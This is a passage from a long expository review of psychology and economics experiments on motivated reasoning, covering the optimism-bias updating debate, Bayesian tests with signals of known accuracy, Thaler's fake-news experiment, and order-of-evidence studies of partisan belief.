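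Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues replied in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the pattern is a statistical artifact. They argued that even people with no wishes could produce it, and they found no optimistic updating in their own five experiments. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* traces the problem they identified to the fact that bad events tend to be rare.

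One difficulty is deciding what counts as bad news. Garrett and Sharot give the example of a woman who thinks that her own chance of being robbed is 10%, because she is careful, but that the average person's is 40%. She learns that the average is 30%. The usual scoring treats this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%, although it is less than the 40% she expected. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, her estimates imply that her odds of being robbed are a sixth of the average person's. If she applies the same ratio to the new figure, she should lower her own estimate from 10% to about 7%. A researcher using the usual scoring would record that she received bad news and changed her estimate in the wrong direction.

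Correcting the labels removes only part of the difficulty. Suppose two people each have good reason to think their odds of an illness are half the average. One believes the average risk is 40%, which puts her own at 25%. The other believes it is 20%, which puts his own at 11.1%. Both then learn that the average is 30%, so each should revise their own risk to 17.6%. Her estimate falls by 7.4 points after good news and his rises by 6.5 after bad news, even though both had misjudged the average by 10 points and neither let a wish affect the answer. If they had thought their odds were twice the average, his estimate would have changed more than hers. If they had thought their odds were average, both estimates would have changed by 10 points.

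The strength of this objection therefore depends on how people actually compare themselves with others. In the simulation by Shah and colleagues, as Garrett and Sharot describe it, the ratio of a person's own odds to the average person's was 0.70 on average. Garrett and Sharot found an average ratio of 1.12 among 32 real participants, not reliably different from 1, and cite another research group that found 1.55. With ratios near or above 1, a person without wishes should show no asymmetry or should respond more to bad news. Garrett and Sharot also report that two studies asked people about the average risk as well as their own, and that people still responded more to good news after the researchers corrected the labels.

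A more direct test compares people's revisions with those that Bayes' rule would produce from their own estimates. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017), 27 people revised their estimates by 1.1 points more after good news than after bad. Under Bayes' rule, their revisions would have been 0.9 points smaller after good news than after bad. Because the statistical effect favored larger revisions after bad news, it could not have caused the optimistic pattern.

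However, this calculation cannot show whether a wish had already influenced people's starting beliefs. For instance, someone may think she drives more safely than most because she likes to think so.

The same task can also produce an asymmetry unrelated to wishes. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that people revised their estimates of *other* people's risks unevenly, and that their prior beliefs could explain this. They concluded that prior beliefs could not explain the asymmetry in people's estimates of their own risk.

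### Positive events and room on the scale

If people find it easier to lower a probability estimate than to raise it, they will look optimistic about unpleasant events such as robbery. They should also look pessimistic about pleasant events such as a promotion, because a lower chance of those is bad news. Shah and colleagues reported this reversal, which would be hard to explain by wishful thinking.

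Garrett and Sharot (2017) blame the choice of events. Reliable statistics on pleasant events are scarce, so Shah and colleagues made theirs up. Some of the events were also nearly certain, such as eating at a favorite restaurant at some point in one's life, and anyone who has already answered 100% cannot raise their estimate after good news. Most of the remaining events were rare, which gave people more room to lower their estimates than to raise them. If the true figure is 20%, a guess can be up to 80 points too high but only 20 points too low.

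Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who guessed at random and then moved their guesses a random part of the way towards the true figure. With the events from two of Shah and colleagues' experiments, these participants seemed optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones in all 1,000 simulations. When the true figures clustered symmetrically around the middle of the scale, a significant asymmetry appeared in only 5% of simulations, the rate expected by chance.

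The demonstration weakens the evidence against optimistic updating, but it also supports Shah and colleagues' main point that an asymmetry in this task need not come from a wish. Garrett and Sharot reply that the original task avoided the problem by restricting answers to between 3% and 77%, and by keeping errors equal in size or adjusting for them.

They then ran an experiment with 142 people and 54 everyday events that might happen in the coming month, whose frequencies centered on 50%. A separate study, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022), also used both kinds of event. The table gives average revisions in percentage points, for healthy participants only in the depression study:

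| | After good news | After bad news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad events, Garrett and Sharot | 10.7 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Good events, Garrett and Sharot | 8.7 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Bad events, depression study | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Good events, depression study | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

Neither study found the reversal that a preference for lower numbers alone would produce. But a wish alone should produce similar differences for good and bad events, and the differences for good events are much smaller. Perhaps people have both a wish that always favors good news and a readiness to lower numbers, which adds to the wish's effect for bad events and subtracts from it for good ones. If the two effects simply add up, the wish would account for about 2.5 points in Garrett and Sharot's experiment and the readiness to lower numbers for 1.6. In the depression study, each would account for 2.3. This division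 is rough because the difference between good and bad events in Garrett and Sharot's experiment could have been chance.

### Events that nobody hopes for or fears

Events that people don't care about provide a simpler test, because wishes can't explain an asymmetry in how people respond to news about them. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered variations of the task with neutral events and 300 participants in total. They again found an asymmetry that looked like optimism, but the results varied across samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

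In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023), Garrett and Sharot reject this finding. They say the events in Burton and colleagues' experiments had an average frequency of about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, which again left estimates more room to move down than up. They also object that the main statistical model did not allow the asymmetry to differ from person to person, which made the result seem more certain than it was. Finally, they point out that Burton and colleagues left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their combined results.

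With all 500 people included, only one of the four other methods of analysis still showed a significant asymmetry. Garrett and Sharot count the remaining three as failures, but those methods gave p-values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. These three results are equally weak grounds for believing in an asymmetry and for denying one.

Garrett and Sharot then tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, with answers limited to between 3% and 77% as in the original task. They analyzed only the events each participant had rated as neutral. They found no asymmetry with either Burton and colleagues' statistical model or the method most earlier studies had used.

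This is the best evidence that the original task does not create the pattern by itself. But they had not registered the study in advance and were hardly neutral about the outcome. Their other analyses also disagreed with one another. In two, people responded more when an event was more common than they had thought, and a third showed the opposite. Burton and colleagues had complained of this kind of inconsistency. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment in *Optimism where there is none*.

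The skewed frequencies that Garrett and Sharot criticize would be a flaw in a study of how people think about laundry detergent, but they support Burton and colleagues' point that an asymmetry doesn't prove a wish. With such frequencies, a design can produce apparent optimism about events that nobody cares about, and a researcher who used only bad events could not have noticed this. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the original design has this fault.

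An experimenter can settle that question for her own study by testing the same people on good, bad and neutral events that cover the same range of frequencies. Any asymmetry for the neutral events measures the combined effect of the scale, the frequencies and people's habits with numbers. She should attribute to wishes at most the amount by which the asymmetry for good or bad events exceeds this. For example, if the asymmetry is 4 points for bad events and 3 for neutral ones, wishes can explain at most 1 point.

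Ditto and Lopez's test-strip experiment could also have a neutral version. Some participants would test themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and others for a harmless quirk of the same enzyme, after hearing that the two conditions were equally rare. If people whose strips indicated the harmless quirk waited as long and retested as often as those whose strips indicated the deficiency, surprise would be enough to explain their scrutiny. If they accepted the result sooner, the extra checking in the deficiency group would be a better measure of how much fear adds, provided that both groups had thought their result equally unlikely.

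## Experiments with messages of known reliability

An experimenter can rarely say how strong the evidence in a poll or a news story is, but she can if she makes the evidence herself. Suppose she asks a participant how probable it is that a political claim is true. She then explains that a computer will display the word TRUE or FALSE, and that it picks the correct word two times out of three. The computer shows TRUE with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of TRUE is 2. If the participant's prior was 60%, seeing TRUE should raise the odds from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. An answer of 65% would be too small a change, and 85% would be too large.

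The computer is equally accurate whether or not its answer suits a participant's politics, so differences in trust, which complicated the climate experiments, can't justify treating the two answers differently. The calculation includes her own prior, so the prior's effect can't be mistaken for a motive's. By Little's theorem, though, a wish that has already raised her prior may leave no trace in what she does next, so these experiments can only detect wishes that influence her again when she receives news.

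### Slow learning and resistance to bad news

Economists have often used this kind of design to study what people believe about themselves. Participants might take an intelligence test and then receive noisy signals about whether they scored in the upper or lower half of a group. Two of the best-known experiments are by Eil and Rao (2011), in *The good news-bad news effect*, and Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing self-confidence*. The economist Michael Thaler writes in *The Fake News Effect* that Möbius and colleagues used only questions with two possible answers, while Eil and Rao asked enough questions to recover each person's whole range of beliefs before and after the news. Both experiments found that people updated more after good news than after bad.

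Other researchers have not always found this. Thaler lists one more experiment that agrees and five that do not. The experiments agree better on something else, which is that people move much less than Bayes' rule requires whatever the news. To separate this general caution from resistance to bad news, we can write:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^β

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a β of 1. Someone who under-reacts has a β below 1, and the question is whether it is lower for bad news than for good. The table shows what three people should say if each begins 50% sure of being in the top half and the signals are right 75% of the time:

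| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 75% | 25% |
| Under-reacts to all news (β = 0.5) | 63% | 37% |
| Under-reacts to bad news only | 75% | 37% |

Only the third person's answers suggest a wish. The second person may doubt that the signals are as accurate as the experimenter claims, or may find probabilities hard to use.

A person who discounts good and bad news equally can still look as if she resists bad news. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that she is in the top half. Bayes' rule would take her to 92% after good news and 57% after bad, but with a β of 0.5 she goes to 87% and 70%. Her belief moves about 5 points too little after good news and 13 points too little after bad. An experimenter should therefore compare the values of β for good and bad news rather than the shortfalls in points.

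General caution also makes a real asymmetry harder to find. If β is 1 for good news and 0.8 for bad, someone who starts at 50% moves up 25 points or down 21. If both values are halved, she moves up 13 or down 11. The gap shrinks while the careless errors in people's answers stay the same size, so the experimenter needs a larger sample to detect it. Thaler thinks this is one reason motivated reasoning has been hard to detect in these experiments.

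### True-or-false signals about politics

In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) gave people noisy signals about whether political claims were true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) adapted his design in *Bayesian or biased?*. In their first study, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 statements from fact-checking websites were to be true, for example that the average American worker's wages rose during Barack Obama's last four years in office. Half of the statements favored the Democrats and half the Republicans, and half of each kind were true. After each rating, participants saw a signal, TRUE or FALSE, that they knew had a two-thirds chance of being right. After going through all 16 statements, they rated them again, with no reminder of their first ratings or the signals.

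A politically biased person would change her beliefs more than Bayes' rule prescribes when a signal favored her party, and less when it did not. Tappin and colleagues found little sign of this. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Kahan also used, ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. This is further evidence against the claim that skilled reasoners are more biased.

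In a second study, with 1,004 people, the researchers told participants only that the signals were right more often than not, and asked them after each signal how accurate they thought the signals were overall. The researchers then used each person's estimate to calculate what that person should believe under Bayes' rule. This time, participants changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule prescribes after both welcome and unwelcome signals, and there was again little evidence that politics was the reason.

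Using people's own estimates of the signals' accuracy can hide the effect of wishes. Someone who starts at 70% and sees TRUE should go to 90% if she thinks the signals are 80% accurate, but only to 74% if she thinks they are 55% accurate. If she chose 55% because she disliked the signal, the calculation would still treat her small movement as correct. The first study avoids this by using the true accuracy, two thirds, for everyone.

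Careless answers could also have hidden a small bias. A Democrat who first rates a pro-Democratic statement 90% likely to be true has more room to drift down than up when she answers again, and drifting down looks like accepting unwelcome news. Tappin and colleagues suggest this as one reason low scorers on the reflection test seemed to lean against their own party. A version with the signals hidden showed that drift could not explain why high scorers did better, but they did not use it to test for political bias among participants as a whole. They also caution that their statements did not concern long-standing disputes such as gun control, where people may care more about the answer.

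In Kunda's caffeine study, the women who drank a lot of coffee rated the evidence harshly but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of disease.

In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a quiz about news on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. Participants then retook the quiz while seeing reports of the correct answers, which were informative but sometimes wrong. They seldom changed their answers, and were less likely to do so when the report contradicted an answer that fitted their views. On the science questions, people who scored higher on an intelligence test showed this tendency more strongly.

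Cefala and colleagues classified people as biased or neutral on each topic based on their existing opinions about it. This suits a study of political opinion better than party labels do, but it again makes beliefs hard to tell apart from wishes, because someone who opposes immigration is probably also more confident in the answers that fit that opinion.

### A message that should change nothing

*The Fake News Effect* (final version 2024) reports an experiment that avoids both general caution and differences in prior belief by sending people a message from which they should learn nothing. One question told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. (It was 53.) Republicans would presumably like the answer to be high, and Democrats would like it low. Participants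 gave the median of their belief, which is the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

Participants then read a message that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. They did not know which source had sent it, and had to say how likely it was to be True News.

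Suppose a woman has guessed 50. By her own account, there is a probability of 1/2 that the answer is above 50 and a probability of 1/2 that it is below. True News says "greater" if the answer is above her guess, and Fake News says "greater" if it is below. So, for her:

P("greater" if the source is True News) = P(answer above 50) = 1/2

P("greater" if the source is Fake News) = P(answer below 50) = 1/2

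The likelihood ratio is 1 for this message and for "less", so if she thought the sources were equally likely before reading either one, she should still think so afterwards. This holds however strong her opinions are, since a Democrat who guesses 45 and a Republican who guesses 60 each think their own guess is equally likely to be too high or too low. General caution makes no difference either, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

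It matters that the message refers to each person's own guess. If everyone had instead read that the rate rose above 54, a Democrat who thought this only 20% likely would have had good reason to lower her trust in the source from 50% to 20%. Kahan's experiment on the reflection test had this problem.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 1,300 Americans who finished, 987 passed his checks on attention and understanding, and he based most of his analysis on the 897 who preferred one party to the other. They answered nine political questions, on subjects such as racial discrimination, refugees, climate change and gun laws, and one about how well they had done compared with other participants. They also answered three neutral questions, about the latitude and longitude of the center of the United States and about a random number.

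On the political questions, people thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News if it suited their party than if it did not, with a standard error of 0.6. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. People also placed more trust in flattering messages about their own performance.

The neutral questions serve as a baseline because people have no answer they hope is true. People trusted politically welcome messages 3.7 points more than messages on neutral questions, and unwelcome ones 4.8 points less. Party loyalty therefore seems to have both raised trust in welcome messages and lowered trust in unwelcome ones.

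Participants had a financial reason to answer honestly. They earned $3 for taking part, and more accurate guesses and judgements raised their chance of a $10 bonus. Answering "50%" to every question about the source would have scored 75 points out of 100. Participants averaged about 66, so they lowered their chance of the bonus by drawing inferences from the messages, although some of the lost points came from mistakes unrelated to politics.

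A year later, Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 new participants, after registering his main predictions. The gap was 7.1 points for political questions with exactly the original wording and 3.5 points for the others, some of which were new. The gap was no longer clearly different from zero for the questions about crime under Obama, the mathematics grades of boys and girls, or the politics of journalists. The overall effect therefore seems real, but its size depends considerably on the question.

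### Whether people gave their true median

The argument requires that people think the answer is equally likely to be above or below the number they give, and a small error in that number would invalidate it. Suppose a Republican gives a number slightly below his true median, so that he thinks the answer is above it with probability 0.545. He should then believe a "greater" message with probability 0.545 and a "less" message with probability 0.455, even if he has no wish about the answer. This 9-point gap is as large as the one in the experiment. If his belief follows a bell curve whose middle half runs from 40 to 60, a guess only about 1.7 too low would produce it.

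This would require people to err systematically *away* from the answer their party prefers, with Republicans guessing too low on crime and Democrats too high. Random errors would not do it, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out. Thaler considers several ways the systematic errors might arise.

People might not understand medians and give their average expectation instead, which differs from the median if their beliefs are lopsided. But they also gave a lower and an upper bound, and about a third of the guesses lay exactly halfway between the two, which suggests a symmetrical belief. For these guesses the gap was, if anything, slightly larger than for the rest.

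Another possibility is that people gamed the scoring. Someone who guesses an absurdly high number knows that the answer is lower, so she can tell which source sent her message. But participants did not know in the first round that a message would follow, and they scored about the same in that round as in later ones. People might also have moved their guesses towards what they thought others would say. Thaler replies that this should have produced a similar pattern on the neutral questions, and it did not. The reply is good but incomplete, since people might want to sound moderate about politics but not care how they sound on questions about latitude.

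The hardest error to exclude is a hasty guess. A person may type a number without deciding whether the true answer is more likely to be above or below it, and only think about that when she reads the message. If she then remembers reasons that favor her party, which she is likely to know better than the other side's, her true median was closer to her party's answer than the number she gave. Thaler found that people spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8), so they did not think longer about one kind, but they could have reconsidered their guess in the same way after both. An experimenter could test this by asking people, before they read any message, to reconsider their guess and say which side of it they would bet on.

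### Expectations about the source

People may also have expected the two sources to behave differently from the experimenter's description. "Fake News" was already a political insult in 2018, and a partisan might have taken it to mean news hostile to his own side. If he expected Fake News to send him an unwelcome message 59% of the time, that expectation alone would justify trusting welcome messages about 9 percentage points more than unwelcome ones, without any wishful thinking.

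Thaler told participants that Fake News never told the truth, but he also tested for this misunderstanding. Half of the participants guessed the answer again after reading the message. Someone who thinks Fake News is hostile should be more influenced by a welcome message than by an unwelcome one they trust equally, because a welcome message would be informative even if it came from Fake News. Thaler found no clear difference in influence between welcome and unwelcome messages that people trusted equally, but he admits that his data are too imprecise to show that nobody thought this way. Plainer names, such as "Source A" and "Source B", would have made the misunderstanding less likely.

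The second guesses also help address the worry that people gave answers that favored their party without believing them. Such a person would presumably have done the same in the first guess, and would have no reason to change it afterwards. But participants were more likely to move their guess in the direction of a message if it suited their party.

Finally, Thaler inferred people's wishes from their party and could not assign them at random. The wish he has in mind is for one's own side to be right, so some of the answers he counts as welcome are unpleasant in themselves, such as that employers discriminate severely against Black applicants, which he expected Democrats to favor. But the design makes other differences between the parties much less important, since they could explain the results only by affecting how people stated their medians or understood the sources. The experiment is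 therefore the strongest evidence so far that political wishes affect how people judge information.

### From bare messages to real evidence

Participants in this experiment could not check anything, whereas a reader of a scientific paper can examine its method. The result therefore concerns trust rather than scrutiny. It also shows the effect of a wish when the evidence is uninformative, and that effect may be smaller when the evidence is informative.

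Expressing the results as odds gives a rough idea of how strongly wishes affect judgment. In Thaler's analysis, the odds people gave to a message's being true were about 1.2 times as high as on neutral questions when the message suited their party, and lower by a factor of about 1.3 when it did not. One of the true-or-false signals in Tappin and colleagues' first study should change the odds by a factor of 2. If a wish of the same strength acted on five unwelcome signals like this in a row, it would reduce their combined effect from a factor of 32 to about 9. A reader would still come to believe the signals, but more slowly than she should. Thaler likewise expects motivated people to become less polarized when they receive precise information.

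The two experiments may disagree about political bias partly because they differed in how much participants had to judge about the source. Tappin and colleagues told participants in their first study how accurate every signal was, which left little to judge. Thaler asked people to judge each message's source, and found that they followed welcome messages more readily only to the extent that they trusted them more. Wishes may influence a judgement about honesty more easily than they influence a calculation from a stated accuracy. Thaler's topics were also more contentious, which could explain the difference just as well.

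### Working out what someone has left unsaid

In daily life, people who receive evidence usually have to ask what the sender chose to leave out. A job applicant who says she finished "in the top ten" of her class probably finished tenth, because if she had finished ninth she would have said "the top nine". In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) studied whether people draw such inferences less readily when the conclusion is unpleasant.

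Participants, mostly students in Berlin, first took an intelligence test. Hagenbach and Saucet then made some of them senders and others receivers. In each of ten games, a receiver had a rank from 1 (best) to 5, and a sender who knew the rank sent a message about it. The message could be vague, such as "1, 2 or 3", but it had to include the true rank. The receiver then guessed the rank and earned more for a closer guess.

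The experimenters randomly varied what was ranked and which guesses earned the sender more. For some receivers, the rank showed where their test score fell among the scores of four other people. For others, it showed where a meaningless number fell among four random numbers. Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed close to 1, and others if the guess was close to 5. Receivers knew what their sender wanted.

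Suppose the sender wants a guess close to 1 and says "1, 2 or 3". If the rank were 1, he would have said so, and if it were 2, he would have ruled out 3. The receiver should therefore guess 3. When people are ranked by intelligence, this is the least flattering conclusion the message allows. If the sender wants a guess close to 5, the same reasoning leads to a guess of 1, the most flattering conclusion.

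Hagenbach and Saucet scored each response to a vague message from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the receiver made the fully sceptical guess. Their estimates for 200 receivers were:

| | Rank in intelligence | Meaningless rank |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism leads to a better rank | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Scepticism leads to a worse rank | 0.47 | 0.58 |

When scepticism implied a worse rank, people were clearly less sceptical of messages about their intelligence than of messages about a meaningless number. When it implied a better rank, they were slightly more sceptical of messages about their intelligence, but that difference could have been chance. Receivers could evidently reason well about these messages, since they did so when the conclusion was pleasant.

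The fully sceptical guess is strictly correct only if senders play as the theory predicts, which they did about 70% of the time. This has little effect on the comparison, because senders did not know whether the rank was about intelligence and behaved much the same in both cases.

Prior beliefs are a more serious concern. Someone who thinks she did well on the test expects a rank near 1. If she is unsure how clever the sender is, this expectation should make her less sceptical when scepticism leads to a worse rank and more sceptical when it leads to a better one, just as a wish to rank well would. Before the games began, Hagenbach and Saucet asked people how well they thought they had done. They report that the lack of scepticism was not explained by confident receivers sticking to their expectations. This eases the concern, although a single measure of confidence may not capture everything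 people expected.

In a later version of the paper, Hagenbach and Saucet offer two models of the receivers' behaviour. In one, a person draws the sceptical inference and then adjusts her belief to something more comfortable. In the other, she reasons in steps and stops sooner when she dislikes where the reasoning is leading, much as Ditto and Lopez's participants stopped turning over cards once they had the answer they wanted. Making people write out every step should help those who stop too soon, but it would do little for those who have already reached the sceptical conclusion and prefer not to believe it.

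## Experiments that vary when people learn the conclusion or their side

Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a real argument about a ballot proposition. Little and Nunnari avoid this problem by giving everyone the same kinds of material and varying the order in which they read it. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. If people's final beliefs depend on the order, they have departed from Bayes' rule, however strong the material was.

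A wish can make the order of evidence matter because it affects only what a person reads once they have the wish. The voter in the earlier example moved from 0.5 to 0.8 on hearing that her party supported a welfare bill. Suppose she also reads a study, of the same quality as those in the earlier examples, finding that the bill would not do what she wants. She should end at 0.47 whichever she learns first. Now suppose she dismisses any criticism of her own party's bills. If she hears of the endorsement first, she ignores the study and stays at 0.8. If she reads the study first, she doesn't yet know that it criticizes her party's bill, so she falls to 0.18, and the endorsement then raises her to 0.47.

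The order in which someone learns facts should not affect her final belief, even when one fact changes the meaning of another. Suppose a medical test is either perfect or worthless, with equal probability, and a reader thinks it 50% likely that a patient is ill. If she sees a positive result first, she should move to 75%. She should then move to 100% if she learns that the test is perfect, or back to 50% if she learns that it is worthless. She should end in the same place if she learns about the test before seeing the result. Someone may honestly find an argument weaker because her party rejects it, but she has no reason to reach a different final belief if she learns her party's position after reading the argument rather than before. This makes varying the order a better test than asking people how persuasive they find an argument.

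Little's theorem implies that the test will miss a wish that acts only as a prior. People might also reconsider what they have read once they know which side it helps. Little and Nunnari think people seldom do this fully, because it takes effort and they cannot reconsider an argument they barely noticed.

An order effect can also arise without a wish if the voter counts her prior twice, as the sceptic did. She will then judge the study more harshly when she already thinks well of the bill, so she will end at 0.54 if she hears of the endorsement first and at 0.47 if she hears of it second.

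### Party endorsements before and after an argument

In their first study, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans. They chose six recent state ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show each participant either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents or the reverse. One would have introduced ranked-choice voting for several offices in Colorado. Participants first said how likely they were to vote for a proposition. They then read the list of politicians and a short argument for or against the proposition, in random order, and answered again.

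The results included patterns that researchers often attribute to motivated reasoning. Participants rated arguments about 10 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the arguments agreed with their initial view. An endorsement from their own party, rather than the other, raised their probability of voting for the proposition by about 12 points. That was more than twice the effect of reading an argument for the proposition rather than one against it. But someone who sincerely thinks her party tends to support good policies would respond to the endorsement the same way.

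In the order test, putting the endorsement first did not clearly change its effect. The effect was 0.8 points *smaller* when the endorsement came first, with a standard error of 0.9, which rules out an increase of more than about 1 point. Order also made no clear difference when participants could earn money by predicting how many members of their own party would support the proposition.

This result rules out only a strong bias, because the arguments had little influence. Reading an argument in favor rather than one against moved people by about 5 points. If everyone who knew the endorsement had ignored every argument that went against it, the endorsement's effect would have grown by only about 2.5 points. An upper limit of 1 point on that growth therefore rules out people ignoring more than about 40% of such arguments.

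Later in the survey, participants saw phrases and said which had appeared in the arguments. Knowing the endorsement beforehand did not reliably help them remember arguments that agreed with it, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an advantage of 5 percentage points.

The propositions also had to be fairly neutral so that either party's endorsement would be believable. Little and Nunnari point out that on an issue such as abortion, people already know where the parties stand. The study is good evidence that a party label alone does little to distort how people read about an unfamiliar proposal, but it cannot show how they read about a cause they have cared about for years.

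### Giving people a side to argue

In the second study, Little and Nunnari removed the party information and randomly assigned another 1,500 people to argue for or against three of the propositions. Participants read four short pieces of information about a proposition, some favorable and some not, and then wrote their argument. They earned a bonus if the researchers found it more persuasive than another participant's. Some participants learned their side before reading the information and others afterwards.

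A side chosen at random gives no evidence about whether a proposition is good, so it should not affect anyone's support for it. But arguing for a proposition rather than against it raised people's final support by about 7 points when they learned their side late and by nearly 12 when they learned it early, a difference of 4.7 points (standard error 1.3). By comparison, replacing four unfavorable pieces of information with four favorable ones raised support by about 10 points.

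The 7-point effect cannot come from biased reading, since these participants did not know their side until they had read everything. Writing the argument may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted their answers to match what they had just written. But both groups wrote arguments, so the extra effect among those who learned their side early needs another explanation. When participants could earn money for accurately predicting how many other people would support the proposition, the effects of side and timing were about half as large but still clear.

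Little and Nunnari also asked people how likely they were to support the proposition after each piece of information. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew they would argue for the proposition moved about 2 points further toward supporting it than people who knew they would argue against it. This accounts for roughly half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use a piece of information in their argument if it helped their side, and this tendency was about 2 percentage points stronger if they knew their side when they read it. The researchers had not registered either test in advance, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

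People who learned their side early did not remember helpful information much better than people who learned their side late. Their advantage in recognizing phrases from that information was 1.7 percentage points larger, with a standard error of 1.3, so the difference could easily be chance. People who learned early may have read everything but given more weight to what they could use.

### Other reasons why order might matter

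The rest of the order effect may not come from reading at all. People who learned their side early tended to move towards it twice, once when they learned it and again when they argued for it. The others learned their side and argued for it at about the same time, and Little and Nunnari suggest that this moved them little more than arguing alone would have. The effect also seems too large to come from biased reading alone. By the same arithmetic as for the first study, ignoring all the information on the other side would have added only about 5 points, and people are unlikely to have ignored nearly all of it.

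The order in which people learn things can affect what they remember even when they have no wish for either side to be right. In a 1972 experiment that Little and Nunnari cite, Bransford and Johnson found that people remembered vague sentences about sorting things into groups better if they were told beforehand that the sentences were about laundry. Knowing her side first might similarly help a reader make sense of a list of arguments, but it should help her remember arguments on both sides, so it would not by itself push her towards her own.

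People also tend to remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle. In both studies, the endorsement or assigned side came first or last, never in the middle, where it would be easiest to forget. If general memory effects had caused the order effect in the second study, the first should probably have shown a similar one. This comparison is only rough, because the second study gave people four pieces of information instead of one, so any bias had more chances to appear.

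Counting a prior twice is a less likely explanation here than in the first study, because a randomly assigned side, unlike an endorsement, gives someone no good reason to think better of a proposition before she reads an argument. If people did count a prior twice, that could only have magnified a shift that was already unjustified.

### Arguing for a conclusion and wanting it to be true

Economists had already run experiments that assigned people to sides at random. According to Little and Nunnari, Babcock and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, and Gneezy and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, both found that a person's side or incentive had more influence when the person learned it before the other information. Schwardmann, Tripodi and Van der Weele (2022) found in field experiments at two international debating competitions that debaters' beliefs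 moved towards the positions they had to defend. However, Pace and colleagues (2025) found no similar order effect in an experiment on carbon emissions, in which people made a decision about consumption instead of arguing.

Like Kunda's history quiz, these experiments assign the motive at random, so people on the two sides have the same prior beliefs on average. But a debater who is assigned a side wants to win, which is not quite the same as wanting her side's conclusion to be true, because she could win with arguments she thinks are false.

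Her belief might change for either of two reasons. She might deceive herself because a sincere speaker is more convincing, which would give her a motive to believe her own side. Or she might concentrate on points she can use and forget that she paid less attention to the others. Then she would be like a lawyer who reads a case file for whatever helps his client and comes away thinking the client's case is stronger than it is, without ever wanting to believe that.

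Zhang and Rand (2025) argue in *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* that the first explanation does not follow from the evidence. According to Little and Nunnari's description of Zhang and Rand's experiment, randomly giving people incentives to pay attention to certain information had an effect similar to randomly assigning them a position to argue. Uneven attention alone may therefore lead people to persuade themselves.

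If so, the results still show that something other than an honest prior can bias how people read. The reader's motive leads her to look for evidence that serves her side, but her belief changes because she fails to allow for the evidence she skipped. Kunda similarly suggests that a wish may affect only which questions people ask. If lopsided attention is the problem, paying a debater to study the other side's evidence should correct it, but this would do less for someone who wants to keep believing her own side. Little and Nunnari suggest having people argue against their own views, so that the same bias would work against their existing beliefs.

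### Making partisans hostile before they read

Hostility towards the other party may also give people a motive. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, first showed about 1,500 Americans an article on whether the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, was raising or lowering health costs. A comparison group read an unrelated text. Both Democrats and Republicans shifted their views towards the evidence, even when it was bad for their party, and they resisted weak evidence no more than strong evidence. In follow-up surveys about 80 and 160 days later, the effects of unwelcome information had faded no faster than those of welcome information.

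In a second experiment, with 4,506 people, Kim varied how partisans felt before they read anything. Some wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties was 6 or 7 points wider after the second task than after the first. Kim also wrote a civil and an insulting version of each article. Both made the same points, but the insulting one called the other side's politicians "idiotic", for example.

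The table shows, on a 100-point scale, how far people's attitudes to the law moved in the direction of the article. The calm group criticized their own party and read a civil article. The hostile groups criticized the other party, read an insulting article, or both.

| | Calm | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome information | 4 | 7 |
| Unwelcome information | 6 | 3 |

Democrats and Republicans in the calm group ended up about as far apart as those who had read an unrelated text, or slightly closer. In the hostile groups, the articles pushed them about 5 points further apart. For instance, a civil article in favor of the law raised support by 6 points among Republicans who had criticized their own party, but had no effect on those who had criticized the Democrats.

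Kim assigned the writing tasks at random, so the groups had the same prior beliefs and values on average. The tasks also did not change opinions of the law among people who read the unrelated text. This rules out the possibility that the hostile groups began with stronger views about health care.

The tasks may still have changed more than people's motives. A Republican who has just listed Democrats' faults has also reminded himself of reasons to distrust an article that sides with Democrats. Merola objects in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that earlier attempts to vary partisan motives included political information, which could affect a reader who wants only to be accurate. Readers also learn something about the author from the insults. But if they used this only to judge the author's reliability, they should also have trusted insulting articles on their own side less.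 In Kim's pooled results, welcome information became more persuasive in hostile conditions, which is hard to explain by a general distrust of rude authors.

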